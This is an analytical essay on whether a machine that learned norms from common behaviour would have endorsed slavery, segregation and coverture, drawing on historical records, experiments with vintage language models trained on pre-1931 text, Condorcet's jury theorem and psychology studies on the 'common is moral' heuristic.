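If enslaved people are counted and all of them rejected their own enslavement, most people in South Carolina and Mississippi would have rejected slavery even if every free person had supported it. Enslaved people were 57% of the population in South Carolina and 55% in Mississippi. In Issaquena County, Mississippi, they were about 92.5%, according to The Society Pages. Across the slave states they were 32%, so a majority against slavery would have required about 26% of free people to agree with them. Nationally, it would have required about 43%.

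Those percentages show only how much support a majority would have required. They still make premise 2 uncertain if every person's view counts equally. A system that sampled opinions from South Carolina's whole population could have found a majority against slavery, even though 81.7% of the state's legislators owned slaves. But no one in 1860 with the means to build such a system was likely to collect that sample.

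### Lunch in a segregated town

Legal segregation shows how a learner can pick up a discriminatory pattern without encountering the rule behind it. Suppose researchers in Birmingham, Alabama, in 1955 had paid 30 white residents to describe an ordinary restaurant lunch, then turned the stories into a script by the method Li and colleagues later used for fast food. The storytellers would have taken it for granted that the customer was white and not mentioned it, and no story would have included a Black customer at the next table.

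Ollie's Barbecue in Birmingham was a real restaurant of this kind. KASU's *Forced to Seat Blacks, Ala. Restaurant Complied With History* (2014) reports that white plumbers sat there beside white doctors and bank presidents. Most of the staff were Black, and the restaurant had some regular Black customers, but it sold them only take-out food.

Section 369 of Birmingham's city code, which Mesa Arts Center's *Birmingham 1963 Primary Resources and Press* reproduces, barred restaurants from serving Black and white people in the same room unless a solid partition at least seven feet high separated them and each side had its own entrance from the street. White diners had no reason to think about this rule, so their stories would have recorded only that they walked in through the front door.

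What the system then learned would depend on how it represented the customer. If the stories called him John and left out his race, the script would apply to anyone, and a robot waiter following it would show a Black customer to a table. That rule would be fairer than the one the storytellers lived under. But if the system learned from film of the dining room, or from stories that stated each person's race, its data would include no Black customer sitting down to eat, so the behaviour would fail any frequency threshold above zero. An agent trained like Quixote, which lost a point in every state outside its stories, would also learn to avoid that situation. Either system would treat the absence of seated Black customers as a norm, without being able to tell whether Black residents disliked barbecue or were forbidden by law to sit down.

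Sanctions would not have helped a learner much, because people usually obeyed the rules and so were rarely punished. The punishments that did occur were recorded in court files. The Legal Defense Fund's *Gober v. City of Birmingham Petition for Writ of Certiorari* describes people whom the city convicted of trespass for refusing to leave the white dining areas of department stores that served them without discrimination everywhere else. A system trained only on customers' stories might never have encountered this rule, which it would have found at once in court records.

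Collecting a few stories from Black residents might not have corrected the script either. If 3 of the 30 storytellers had been Black, they might have described ordering food and carrying it home. Scheherazade discarded steps that appeared in too few stories, so it could have dropped those accounts as outliers. The designers would have needed a separate script for each group, and they would have thought of that only if they already saw race as relevant to how people ate lunch.

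The absence of Black diners could also outlast the law. Birmingham repealed section 369 on July 23, 1963, according to Hall Approved's *Thomas v. City of Birmingham*, and in 1964 the Supreme Court ruled that Ollie's had to obey the new federal Civil Rights Act. Yet Nathan Turner Junior, who grew up nearby, told WBHM's *Ollie's Barbecue* that he doesn't remember Black people going there even after the court case. He thought the owners' long legal fight had put them off. This is one man's memory, and a former owner recalls that Black civil rights leaders came in the day after the decision. But if Turner is right about the usual customers, film of the dining room would have looked much the same in 1955 and 1965, although the legal rule had been reversed in between.

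Officials sometimes mistook a pattern the law had produced for a custom, as a learning system would. In a case from about 1950, Birmingham's segregation ordinance stopped Mary Means Monk from building a home on a plot she had bought. A city official testified that the people, not the city commission, had created residential segregation. When the lawyer asked what prevented the plaintiffs from building, apart from the ordinance and its enforcement, the official answered, "Nothing except the ordinance, that I know of," according to the Legal Defense Fund's *City of Birmingham v. Monk Brief for Appellees*.

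### A wife's property

Discrimination against married women fits premise 2 better than slaveholding does. Under the legal doctrine of coverture, a woman lost ownership and control of her property when she married. This applied automatically to every wife unless a contract or state law made an exception, so a system that counted marriages would have classified the husband's control as typical at any ordinary threshold.

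A learner looking only for punishments would have missed one of the most extensive restrictions on free adults in the country, because few punishments were used to enforce it. If a wife tried to sell land that the law had placed under her husband's control, the sale generally had no legal force, so nobody needed to punish her.

The evidence from statements and private arrangements is more mixed. Chiswick and Robinson describe how slaveholding parents used wills and marriage contracts to let their daughters keep control of inherited property. These families evidently did not want coverture to apply to their own daughters. But the property was often enslaved people, and the parents wanted to keep it in the family, so a learner would have been wrong to take the contracts as evidence of support for women's equality.

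The records also understate what women did. Chiswick and Robinson found that the 1850 census listed men as the holders of 90% of enslaved people, and that married women were less likely than other free women to appear as slaveholders. But white women took part in more than 30% of transactions in the New Orleans slave market, according to research they cite, though they caution that the city may not have been representative. The 1850 census enumerators asked only free men about their occupations, so a system trained on the returns would have found no free women with jobs.

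### Whose words and acts survive

The choice of questions limited what later readers could learn from the same census. In 1849 an advisory board of leading statisticians proposed recording each enslaved person's name and birthplace, and how many children each woman had borne and how many were still alive. According to Hacker and colleagues, southern congressmen feared critics would use the answers against slavery and succeeded in cutting the number of questions. The final form left out all these details but kept a space for the slaveholder's name.

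The form did cover escapes, which are some of the best behavioural evidence that enslaved people rejected their condition. Enumerators had to record how many people had escaped from each holding in the past year and had not been returned, so the figures omit anyone slave catchers had brought back. IPUMS's *Fugitive slave (on slave record)*, the guide to these data, warns that enumerators did not collect the information systematically and that it is not nationally representative.

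Very few escapes were recorded, so a system that took the numbers at face value would have concluded that nearly all enslaved people accepted their situation. Engerman and colleagues regard the low numbers as evidence that slavery was not about to collapse in 1860. But they add that plantation discipline proved very insecure wherever the fighting came near, and that slavery broke down over broad areas as the Union army advanced. People who had stayed under the threat of capture left or stopped obeying once the threat weakened. Their earlier conduct was therefore poor evidence of what they approved of, as is anything people do under threat.

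Testimony was easier to get into print when it suited a publisher. In Boston in 1845, the American Anti-Slavery Society published Frederick Douglass's account of his life in slavery. Most enslaved people had no such publisher, and few could write. Surviving plantation records are also biased, because they come disproportionately from large, prosperous estates. According to figures that Chiswick and Robinson cite, most slaveholders owned five people or fewer.

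Abolitionist writing may be more common in the surviving record than abolitionist opinion was in the population. Campaigners print pamphlets to change minds, while people content with the law have less reason to write about it. Later librarians may also have been more likely to preserve and digitise authors their own generation admired. If 5% of free people were abolitionists but wrote 30% of the surviving pages on slavery (both figures are invented), a system that counted pages would make their view look six times as common as it was. No one seems to have measured the size of this effect. *History LLMs*, by Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, reports a related caution from a workshop on models trained on historical text, that such models inherit inequalities in which archives survive, which documents are digitised and which languages dominate. The enslaved are underrepresented in those archives,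 and their best-known allies may be overrepresented. An abolitionist minister in Boston did not write what a field hand in Mississippi would have written, so the two distortions need not cancel out.

### Where the premise holds

Whether premise 2 is true therefore depends on the practice, the signal and the population:

| Practice and population | Acts | Approval | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slaveholding, free southerners in 1860 | Minority, except among legislators | Probably a majority, but unmeasured | Slaveholding permitted |
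| Slaveholding, all southerners in 1860 | Minority | Uncertain; probably rejected in South Carolina and Mississippi | Slaveholding permitted, resistance punished |
| Slaveholding, northerners in 1860 | Almost none | Unmeasured | Banned by the states, with federal protection for southern owners |
| Whites-only dining, Birmingham in 1955 | Typical | Depends on whether Black residents count | Required by law, but punishment seldom visible |
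| Husband's control of a wife's property | Typical | Unmeasured, with some families contracting out | Built into the law, with little need to punish |

The premise that slavery would have registered as typical is weakest for the simplest learner, one that counts how many people own slaves. It is strongest for a system that learns from southern laws and punishments, or from the opinions of free white southerners. The historical objection would be stronger if "typical" were replaced with "permitted by the people able to punish it". Slavery in the South, segregation in Birmingham and coverture all meet that description, whatever share of the population took part or approved.

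## What language models trained only on old text say

Premise 3 of the historical objection is that the system would have endorsed slavery and legal discrimination. Researchers can now begin to test it with vintage language models, which are trained from scratch only on text written before a chosen date. The results so far give the premise some support on legal discrimination, but no one seems to have published a comparable test on slavery.

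### Building a model without later text

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, which the three released in April 2026 and which was the largest vintage model they knew of. They gathered English books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions from before 1931 because American copyright on works from that period has expired. Software had to transcribe all of this text from scans of printed pages, and it made many mistakes. Models trained on the uncorrected software transcriptions reached 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions with the same computing power. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%.

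After this training, a model can continue a text but can't hold a conversation. Teaching it with modern chat transcripts would also have taught it modern attitudes, so Levine and colleagues began with regularly structured old books, such as etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then used a current model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to rate how well talkie followed instructions, and trained it further on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that feedback from a modern model inevitably makes talkie's behaviour less true to its period.

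Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, controlled this stage more tightly for their model, TypewriterLM. Apart from common function words such as "the", every word in a training answer had to appear in the old passage it was based on. Modern software helped write and select the questions but supplied no new vocabulary for the answers. Göttlich and colleagues built Ranke-4B, a family of models with several cutoffs, the earliest in 1913. They judge that such models reproduce a period's beliefs and moral judgments more reliably than modern models do. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, did the same kind of work for Polish on a much smaller budget, training three models for about $104.

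The table compares the four projects. Parameters are the adjustable numbers a model learns, and tokens are the words and pieces of words it learns from.

| Model | Text | Parameters | Size of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | English, up to 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens |
| TypewriterLM | English, 1700–1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens |
| Ranke-4B | English, ending between 1913 and 1946 | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens |
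| Wieszcz-XIX | Polish, 1800–1918 | 47 to 349 million | 6.7 billion tokens |

### Asking a modern model to play the part

Telling a current model to answer as a Virginian of 1800 would be much cheaper than training one only on old text. Göttlich and colleagues object that the instruction cannot remove what the model learned about later events, just as a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement cannot un-know the Second World War. Premise 3 raises a further problem, because a modern model that plays a planter convincingly has learned from what later historians and novelists wrote about planters. Its performance therefore can't show what a learner would have concluded from the planters' world alone.

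Early attempts also got the style wrong. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) gave GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914 and asked it to continue them in the same style. A model trained to date prose most often placed the results in the twenty-first century, and showing GPT-4o twenty examples instead of one did not help. The researchers also tested a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, and the dates assigned to its output closely matched those assigned to real passages. Experts asked to judge whether modern models' answers were plausible for 1914 found this hard, partly because they had to decide how ethnocentric an answer needed to be.

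Newer models have largely overcome the problem of style. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested them with *Chronologic*, a set of 866 questions based on English texts from 1831 to 1930. When GPT-6 Astra wrote for a given year, its prose usually looked as if it came from within four years of that date. It scored 71 out of 100 on writing passages that fit a particular social setting, compared with 33 for the conversational version of talkie and about 90 for authentic text.

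The same researchers found, however, that the newest models exaggerate the ways old prose departs from present norms. They may make female characters too pious, for example. This error would be especially harmful in a test of premise 3, because exaggerating the prejudice people now expect of the past could make endorsement look more common than it was.

When Underwood and colleagues measured probabilities instead of written answers, talkie scored higher than the other models they could test this way. They compared the probability each model gave to an authentic answer with those it gave to wrong or anachronistic ones. On questions about missing sentences and phrases, talkie gave the authentic answer the highest probability 40% of the time, compared with 18% for a model of the same design trained on modern web text. The gap is good evidence that the training text itself makes talkie more faithful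 to its period, although the researchers considered no model's score high enough to be a firm basis for historical research.

### Twelve unfinished sentences

The most direct evidence on premise 3 comes from an experiment that Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues published in September 2026 in *Time Machine Experiments*. They took eight moral questions from Gallup polls that began between the mid-1930s and 1969, and four from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey whose relevant questions date from 1972 onwards. They turned each question into a sentence that stopped just before the verdict. For example, a 1936 question about whether a married woman should earn money if her husband could support her became a sentence about such a woman taking a job. The other sentences concerned contraception, abortion, euthanasia, the death penalty, striking children, interracial marriage,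 sex before marriage, same-sex relations, employing an openly gay teacher, women in high political office and police permits for buying guns.

The researchers compared talkie with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Each model produced a one-word judgment and then, in a separate step, a reason. The researchers collected 25 answers per sentence from each model and counted the most frequent side as its position. The two models' positions were opposite on ten of the twelve sentences.

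For each sentence, Yakura and colleagues also chose one answer to represent talkie. In these answers, marriage between a man and a woman of different races was "unsuccessful", because "differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". Striking or spanking a misbehaving child was "justifiable", because "it prevents him from doing worse".

The answer on marriage matters most for the historical objection. Many American states still banned interracial marriage in 1930, when talkie's training text ends, and the Supreme Court did not strike down the last of those bans until 1967. talkie's usual answer was that such marriages were "unsuccessful", which fits premise 3. The fit is imperfect, because someone could expect a marriage to fail and still think the couple should be free to try. But the reason in talkie's answer was racial difference itself, not the hostility of neighbours or the law.

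Across the 25 draws, talkie's verdicts on the sentence about striking children were split, as they were on euthanasia. This is closer to frequency matching than to majority amplification, since talkie produced both views and the researchers then chose one to represent it. Someone who saw only the chosen answer would think that talkie consistently favoured hitting children.

GPT-5.5, by contrast, tended to settle on a single verdict word for each sentence. But in 94 of 300 initial draws, it commented on the question instead of taking a position. The researchers then restricted it to two possible sides, but did not do the same with talkie. Part of the contrast on the ten sentences may therefore come from making GPT-5.5 choose.

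The choice of questions also made disagreement likely. To find candidates in the General Social Survey, Yakura and colleagues ranked questions by how far public opinion had moved between the earliest and latest surveys. They describe the final set as a sample of contested moral positions, so ten out of twelve doesn't estimate how often a learner from 1930 would disagree with a current model about morality in general. The two would presumably agree on other moral questions, such as whether theft and unprovoked murder are wrong.

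The researchers compared talkie's verdicts with the oldest available survey results. The verdicts matched the polls on five of the eight Gallup questions. Tossing a coin would produce at least five matches about 36% of the time, so this is weak evidence that talkie represents the public of its day. The surveys also came too late for a fair comparison. Gallup's polls began in 1935, and the survey figure on abortion dates from 1962, more than thirty years after talkie's text ends. Talkie could also reflect its text accurately and still disagree with a poll, because surviving print overrepresents educated people.

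In the experiment's free conversations, participants often challenged talkie for endorsing equality in the abstract while judging particular groups unequally. This suggests that general principles may not correct a common prejudice, which weakens the hope that a system trained in 1800 would have learned the principle of equality from the Declaration of Independence and applied it to slavery. The evidence is informal, since one researcher read and grouped the transcripts, but it fits the behaviour of many people at the time, who also held both views.

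The conversations also changed what 240 participants in the United States and Britain thought of people a century ago. On a seven-point scale, the average rating of how much those people valued kindness and honesty fell from 5.49 to 4.66 among participants who used talkie, but only from 5.54 to 5.39 among those who used GPT-5.5.

None of the twelve sentences concerned slavery or segregation. Yakura and colleagues rewrote a 1954 question about a Supreme Court decision as a sentence about teaching children of different races in the same schools, but left it out of the final set. That sentence would be a good next test of premise 3, because segregated schools were lawful in much of the United States throughout the last decades covered by talkie's training text. Anyone with the model could run the test now.

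### Reproducing a prejudice and endorsing it

A language model can continue a planter's letter with a defence of slavery without endorsing slavery. The output of Kocur's Polish models depended heavily on the opening they were given. When Kocur gave two of them the period phrase for "The Jewish question in Galicia", the usual heading for debates about the place of Jews in that Austrian province, both continued with antisemitic newspaper prose. The 107-million-parameter model described a stock figure of the time, a Jewish tavern-keeper who spread drunkenness and was unfit for public office. The 349-million-parameter model imitated a demographic study and invented its statistics, putting 700,000 foreign Jews in the province but giving it a total of 82,000 a few lines away. When Kocur gave the larger model the neutral opening "We are informed from Warsaw that", it produced a birth notice that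 mentioned no ethnic group.

Two prompts are too few to measure how often prejudice appears, so Kocur also generated 2,577 continuations from passages that named no national, ethnic or religious group. Of these, 320 (about 12%) named one. Kocur read 32 of the 320, selected at random, and judged 3 to be prejudiced. If that proportion holds for the rest, roughly 1% of continuations from neutral openings contain prejudice against a named group. The sample was so small that the true rate could be several times higher or lower. Automated judging did not help, because five current language models applied the same written criterion to an earlier version of the list of continuations and gave rates that differed by a factor of more than six.

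The low rate of antisemitic continuations doesn't mean the models were free of their sources' prejudices. An antisemitic newspaper would still print mostly weather, prices and birth notices. The continuations show that the models had learned antisemitic discourse and that a prompt could bring it out. To show endorsement, a researcher would have to ask for a verdict in several neutral wordings and check whether it stayed the same.

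The twelve sentences come closer to that standard because Yakura and colleagues removed openly moral words from the openings, but small changes in wording still had large effects on talkie's output. It completed "For a woman to end a pregnancy" as if the phrase referred to childbirth until the researchers added the word "deliberately". When they used "because" to ask for a reason, talkie only repeated its verdict, but "The reason is that" fixed the problem. An instruction to avoid circular reasoning made the answers worse, since words from the instruction turned up in them. These were failures of comprehension, not changes of moral position, but they show the risk of relying on a single wording, especially with a model much less capable than those people use every day.

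### Text from after the cutoff

A vintage model's actual cutoff is the date of the newest text in its training data, and later text gets in easily. An earlier, smaller version of talkie had information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal laws, although its training text was supposed to end in 1930. Levine and colleagues report that the 13-billion-parameter version also has some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. They had used a program to filter out documents with anachronistic phrases, but it missed some.

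Some text from after TypewriterLM's cutoff leaked into its training data, which would matter directly in a test on segregation. Asked about the end of segregation in the United States, an early version correctly described the Civil Rights Act of 1964, passed 51 years after the cutoff. Luo and colleagues traced the probable source to the *Journal of the House of Representatives*. The library catalogue listed the whole series under 1789, the year it began, so recent volumes passed the date filter. An opinion about women's work has no such date to search for. The researchers warn that leaked social values are harder to find than leaked facts, because someone has to draw out particular answers and judge them.

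Other builders ran into similar problems. Kocur found the word "Hitler" in 331 documents that were meant to date from 1918 or earlier. After removing 3,733 documents, Kocur estimated that known later writing still made up between 0.04% and 0.38% of the text. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes an attempt to build a Classical Chinese model with a cutoff of 1840. The first version dated books by the first dynasty name in their opening lines, so it assigned the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the sixth-century Liang dynasty.

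For the moral tests, the direction of the error matters more than its size, because later text and feedback from modern models would mostly push a vintage model towards present-day views. They are therefore unlikely to explain talkie's verdict on interracial marriage, which goes the other way. But if a vintage model condemned a practice that people of its period accepted, leakage would be one of the first explanations to rule out.

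Yakura and colleagues also leave it unclear which version of talkie they tested. One appendix describes the model as not instruction-tuned, while another refers to the instruction-tuned system. The difference matters because Claude models helped to train the instruction-tuned version. Repeating the experiment with both versions would show whether that training changed any of the twelve verdicts.

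### The missing test on slavery

Parliament abolished slavery in most of the British Empire in 1833, and the United States abolished it in 1865. TypewriterLM's text runs to 1913 and talkie's to 1930, so both models learned from decades of text whose writers took abolition for granted. If either model condemned slavery, the condemnation might come from schoolbooks written after the Civil War, and we would learn little from it about a system trained in 1850. A defence of slavery would also be hard to interpret, because TypewriterLM's text comes mainly from 1800 to 1900 and so mixes proslavery writing from before the war with condemnations from after it.

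Models with earlier cutoffs exist, but none is suitable. TimeCapsuleLLM was trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, a period that runs past both abolitions. It is also too weak to question. When Luo and colleagues asked it about 394 historical events from before its cutoff, it got none fully right. Liu's repaired model has an early enough cutoff, since its training text was selected to end before 1840 and thins out from about 1820. But Liu measured how well the model predicted later court histories, not what it would call acceptable, and a model trained on Classical Chinese books can't show what a system in Virginia would have learned. The training text of *presci-6L256d* stops at 1543, but the model has only 17.7 million parameters, cannot answer questions and becomes incoherent within a paragraph.

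The main obstacle is the amount of text. Kocur uses a common rule of thumb that a model needs about 20 tokens of text per parameter, which is exactly talkie's ratio. By that rule, if 15 billion of TypewriterLM's 54 billion training tokens dated from before 1860 (the real figure may be quite different), they would support a model of about 750 million parameters, smaller than TimeCapsuleLLM. Training on the same text more than once helps somewhat, and Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931. A usable model trained only on text from before the Civil War may therefore become possible, although nobody has yet shown that enough American text from the period survives in readable form.

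A researcher could ask such a model about slavery in many neutral wordings and report the share of verdicts on each side instead of one representative answer. Questions about theft and broken promises would show whether the model could make moral judgments at all. Training one model on southern newspapers and another on northern ones would show how closely the verdicts followed local opinion. If the southern model condemned slavery in most of its answers, and leakage could not explain this, premise 3 would fail for that model because premise 1 misdescribes it. The model would have learned the majority's opinion without using it as the standard for its judgments.

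## Whether commonness is evidence that a practice is acceptable

Premise 4 of the historical objection is that the commonness of slavery and legal discrimination was not good evidence that they were acceptable. Testing this premise requires asking when commonness is evidence of acceptability at all.

An observation supports a claim when it is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Commonness therefore supports acceptability only to the extent that acceptable practices catch on more often than unacceptable ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the acceptable ways of behaving in a shop catch on but only a tenth of the unacceptable ones do, because they annoy nearly everyone. Someone who gave a practice a 1 in 2 chance of being acceptable should raise that to 5 in 6 after learning that it is common. But a practice that enriches people who can force it on others may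 catch on half the time whether it is acceptable or not. Learning that such a practice is common would leave the chance at 1 in 2.

### Custom as tested experience

The politician and writer Edmund Burke gave a classic defence of inherited practice in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790). He thought each person's stock of reason was small, and that people would do better to draw on "the general bank and capital of nations and of ages". Many generations have had the chance to notice the faults of an old custom, and a reformer who sees no point in it may not know what it prevents.

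The economist Friedrich Hayek explained how common rules could come to be useful, notably in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) and *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1973–79). Groups follow different rules, usually without knowing why the rules work. Those with useful rules grow, attract newcomers and are imitated, while others shrink or change their rules. The surviving rules then carry information that no member of the group could put into words. A machine that copied them would benefit from this long process of selection without understanding it, much as people do.

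This is a good argument for many of the norms a machine needs. Kim and colleagues describe a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. Keeping right is correct only because other people do it, so commonness is close to being the whole reason for the rule. (They add that the same wheelchair, trained on a crowded New York street, might have learned to jostle.)

Slavery fits the argument badly. Hayek's kind of selection favours rules that help a group survive and grow, and slaveholding societies did both for thousands of years at the expense of the people they enslaved. Hayek also preferred rules that people follow voluntarily, because individuals can then break a rule and others can see what happens. Enslaved people could not try the alternative, and by the 1850s several southern US states had stopped even willing owners from freeing anyone. Burke himself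 did not think slavery's long history made it acceptable. Around 1780 he drafted a code to regulate slavery and the slave trade, hoping it would gradually end both.

### One hundred and one judges

The French mathematician Condorcet offered a different reason to trust what most people think. His jury theorem, published in 1785, applies to a group voting on a question with one correct and one incorrect answer. If the voters judge independently and each has the same probability p, greater than one half, of being right, a majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and the probability that it is right approaches 1 as the group grows. For 101 voters, that probability is the sum of C(101,k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ for k from 51 to 101, which is about 98% when p = 0.6. Under these conditions, a machine that polled enough people of modest moral insight should get the right answer nearly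 every time.

With p = 0.4, the same formula gives about 2%. Condorcet knew that large groups magnify bad judgment as well as good, and he worried about assemblies of prejudiced voters. He had also published a tract against slavery in 1781, when France's Caribbean colonies depended on slave labour.

Shared interest can make people more likely to judge a practice wrongly than correctly, because those who profit from it have a motive to find it acceptable. In Mississippi, 73.4% of state legislators held slaves, so a group of 101 legislators would have included about 74 slaveholders. If each slaveholder had a 40% chance of judging slavery correctly and each of the other 27 had a 60% chance, the majority would have been right about 17% of the time.

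A shared upbringing breaks the independence condition. Suppose that 101 judges grew up listening to the same preacher. The preacher is right 60% of the time, and so is each judge when thinking independently. If each judge repeats the preacher's view half the time and thinks independently otherwise, the majority almost always sides with the preacher. The majority is then right about 60% of the time, the same as a single judge, compared with 98% if all the judges always thought independently.

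| 101 judges | Chance of a correct majority |
|---|---|
| Each right 60% of the time, independently | 98% |
| Each right 40% of the time, independently | 2% |
| 74 right 40% of the time and 27 right 60%, independently | 17% |
| Each right 60% of the time, repeating one preacher on a quarter of occasions | 66% |
| Each right 60% of the time, repeating one preacher on half of occasions | 60% |

Apart from Mississippi's share of slaveholders, these inputs are invented, and nobody can measure how often a Virginian of 1800 was right about ethics. But the direction of the effect doesn't depend on the exact numbers. A learner that polled only free southerners would have collected many opinions shaped by the same financial interest and the same schooling. It would also have left out enslaved people, who knew most about what slavery was like and whose own interests would have pushed their opinions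 in the opposite direction.

The commonness of a practice is better evidence that it is acceptable when the people who accept it can expect to be on either side of it. Majority opinion is more trustworthy about promises, for example, because almost everyone both makes promises and relies on them. Nobody gains much, then, by approving of promise-breaking in general.

### How the usual comes to seem natural

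In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), John Stuart Mill accepted that the general adoption of a practice can be strong evidence that it serves good ends, but only if people had adopted or kept it because experience had shown them that it worked. He argued that men's authority over women did not meet this condition because no society had ever tried equality and compared the results. He traced that authority to men's greater physical strength, an advantage that the law later turned into a right.

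People then wrongly believed the arrangement was natural because, as Mill put it, "everything which is usual appears natural". He pointed out that slaveholders in the American South had also claimed that white people's rule over Black people was natural.

A custom can produce the observations that seem to justify it, which helps explain how most people can be wrong without anyone lying. If custom keeps women out of medicine, nobody sees a woman succeed as a doctor, and the absence of women doctors looks like proof that women are unsuited to the work. A learner watching Ollie's Barbecue in 1955 would have faced the same problem, because segregation had produced the all-white dining room. Mill thought women's apparent consent was poor evidence too, because men wanted willing obedience and had shaped girls' education to obtain it.

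### The "common is moral" experiments

Psychologists have since tested whether commonness changes people's moral judgments. *The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic* (Lindström, Jangard and colleagues, 2018) reported nine experiments on altruistic and selfish behaviour. Participants watched other people play a public goods game, in which each player receives money and chooses how much to keep and how much to invest for the group's benefit. The researchers varied how common each kind of choice was and asked participants to judge it.

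Karolinska Institutet's *Behaviour is considered more moral the more common it is* (2017) describes research in which participants always considered generosity more moral than selfishness. But they judged either behaviour to be more moral, and less deserving of punishment, when it was common. They also judged common behaviour faster, and commonness affected how willing they were to pay to punish selfish players. Andreas Olsson, who led the research, said he was surprised by this tolerance of selfishness and that the inference from "common" to "right" is flawed.

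Some tolerance of common selfish behaviour may be reasonable. A player who keeps the money when everyone else does may only be avoiding exploitation, which is less selfish than it looks. This excuse is harder to apply to the results of *Common Actions Normalize Inequality in Third-party Morality*, which reports three experiments with 905 people. Participants judged identical differences in payoff less harshly when a common action had produced them than when a rare one had. If people also react this way outside the laboratory, their moral judgments are least reliable about widespread unfairness, and the historical objection depends on their judging it reliably.

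Other experiments found much smaller effects on people's own moral views. *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs* (Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues, 2024) reports six studies with 2,671 participants. In five of them, participants rated everyday behaviours, such as cheating on a test or stealing a coworker's lunch, on scales from 0 to 100. They later rated the same behaviours again after being told that either 20% or 80% of the people in the scenario behaved that way.

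The pooled results cover only the behaviours that people tend to view negatively, because ratings of the positive ones were already close to the maximum. The effects of learning that a behaviour was common, in standard deviations, were:

| Rating | Change |
|---|---|
| How far other people approve of it | 0.81 |
| How moral other people think it is | 0.47 |
| How likely the participant would be to do it | 0.08 |
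| How moral the participant thinks it is | 0.007 |

The last figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Participants treated commonness as strong evidence about other people's opinions but hardly changed their own. Learning that a behaviour was rare did lower their own moral rating slightly, by 0.08 standard deviations.

The results conflict with those of Lindström and colleagues, and with earlier experiments in which Eriksson, Strimling and Coultas found that information about how common a behaviour is influenced participants' own moral judgments. The methods may explain part of the difference, because watching many rounds of a game might affect people more than reading one statistic about familiar conduct, on which they already have firm views.

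When Deutchman and colleagues told participants that unfair or unconventional behaviour was common, the participants rated it as slightly more moral. They rated harmful behaviour, such as theft or spreading a nasty rumour, as slightly less moral whether they learned that it was common or rare. People seem least swayed by how common a behaviour is when they recognise a victim. A slaveholder who regarded slavery as a matter of property or custom, and did not count the enslaved person's suffering as a wrong, would have been more likely to be swayed by how common slavery was.

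When people call something "normal", they can mix what is common with what is good. Bear and Knobe (2017), in *Normality*, asked 92 people about 20 subjects, such as how many hours of television a person watches in a day. One group estimated the average amount, another gave the ideal and a third said what was normal. For television, the mean answers were 4.00 hours for the average, 2.34 for the ideal and 3.03 for the normal amount. The normal amount fell between the average and the ideal for 14 of the 20 subjects, including television. In a further experiment, participants saw 100 pictures of an imaginary hunting tool in various lengths, each with a grade for quality. They then used a slider to show the length of a "normal" one, and both the typical length and the best length influenced their answers.

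Bear and Knobe mainly found that ideals affect what people call normal, so their results are not direct evidence that commonness makes things seem right. For some answers, the ideal had almost no influence. Participants put the average share of middle school students who are bullied at 27.6%, the normal share at 27.3% and the ideal share at 2.3%. A machine that reads that a practice is "normal" therefore can't tell how much the writer means that it is common and how much that it is acceptable. In *Caught in the normalisation trap*, a newspaper article, Bear and Knobe wrote that people can separate the typical from the acceptable but usually do not stop to do so.

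### Whether people learn norms any better

Someone who defends learning norms from how common a behaviour is can reply that people learn this way too. Earlier work by Deutchman and colleagues found that by the age of six, children's beliefs about what others approve of respond to information about what is common. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* covers 150 combinations of a behaviour and a situation, and reports a correlation of 0.84 between how common people thought a behaviour was and how appropriate they rated it. A newcomer who guessed what was appropriate from what was common would seldom be far off. If that is good enough for a child or an immigrant, it seems unfair to demand more of a machine.

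The comparison is only partly accurate. Most participants in Deutchman's experiments could conclude that other people approved of something without approving of it themselves. A machine that classes conduct as acceptable once it is common enough cannot separate the two judgements.

People also respond to what an act does to someone. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* reports experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. Participants mainly punished partners who had betrayed them when they themselves had cooperated, whether betrayal was common or rare. They punished betrayal more when most partners cooperated, so commonness had some influence, but they didn't punish behaviour merely for being unusual.

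A machine could also do better than people by giving equal weight to what different racial groups do. Goldring and Heiphetz (2020) found that commonness within participants' own racial group affected their moral judgments more than commonness in other groups. White southerners with the same tendency would have given more weight to what other white southerners did than to what Black southerners did. However, few designers in 1850 would have wanted a machine to weigh both groups equally.

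Even if people were as prone to this mistake as machines, commonness would be no better as evidence. Replacing many people with one machine could also make the mistake harder to average out. People who learn from their neighbours still have some independent experiences, whereas 101 copies of one model are like the judges who all repeat the preacher.

### The dispute over Delphi

Critics of machine ethics have mostly objected on logical grounds to treating commonness as evidence that a practice is acceptable. Kim and colleagues, for example, object that observed values include those of slaveholding societies. A designer can keep such values out of the training data, but the machine's norms then rest on the designer's principles instead of on observed behaviour. Kim and colleagues think this is reasonable as long as the designer states the principles carefully and justifies them.

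The Moral Machine website collected more than 30 million responses to dilemmas about self-driving cars. Its designers left race out of the scenarios. If they had included it, the responses could have recorded racial bias, which a car might then have acted on. But leaving race out was also an ethical choice, and the responses could not justify it.

The logical objection refutes the premise that machines ought to reflect whatever people value, but not the weaker premise that common practices are usually acceptable, which allows for a terrible exception. To show that the weaker premise shouldn't be relied on in the case of slavery, a critic needs the argument from interest and shared upbringing, which gives a reason to expect commonness to be unreliable evidence there.

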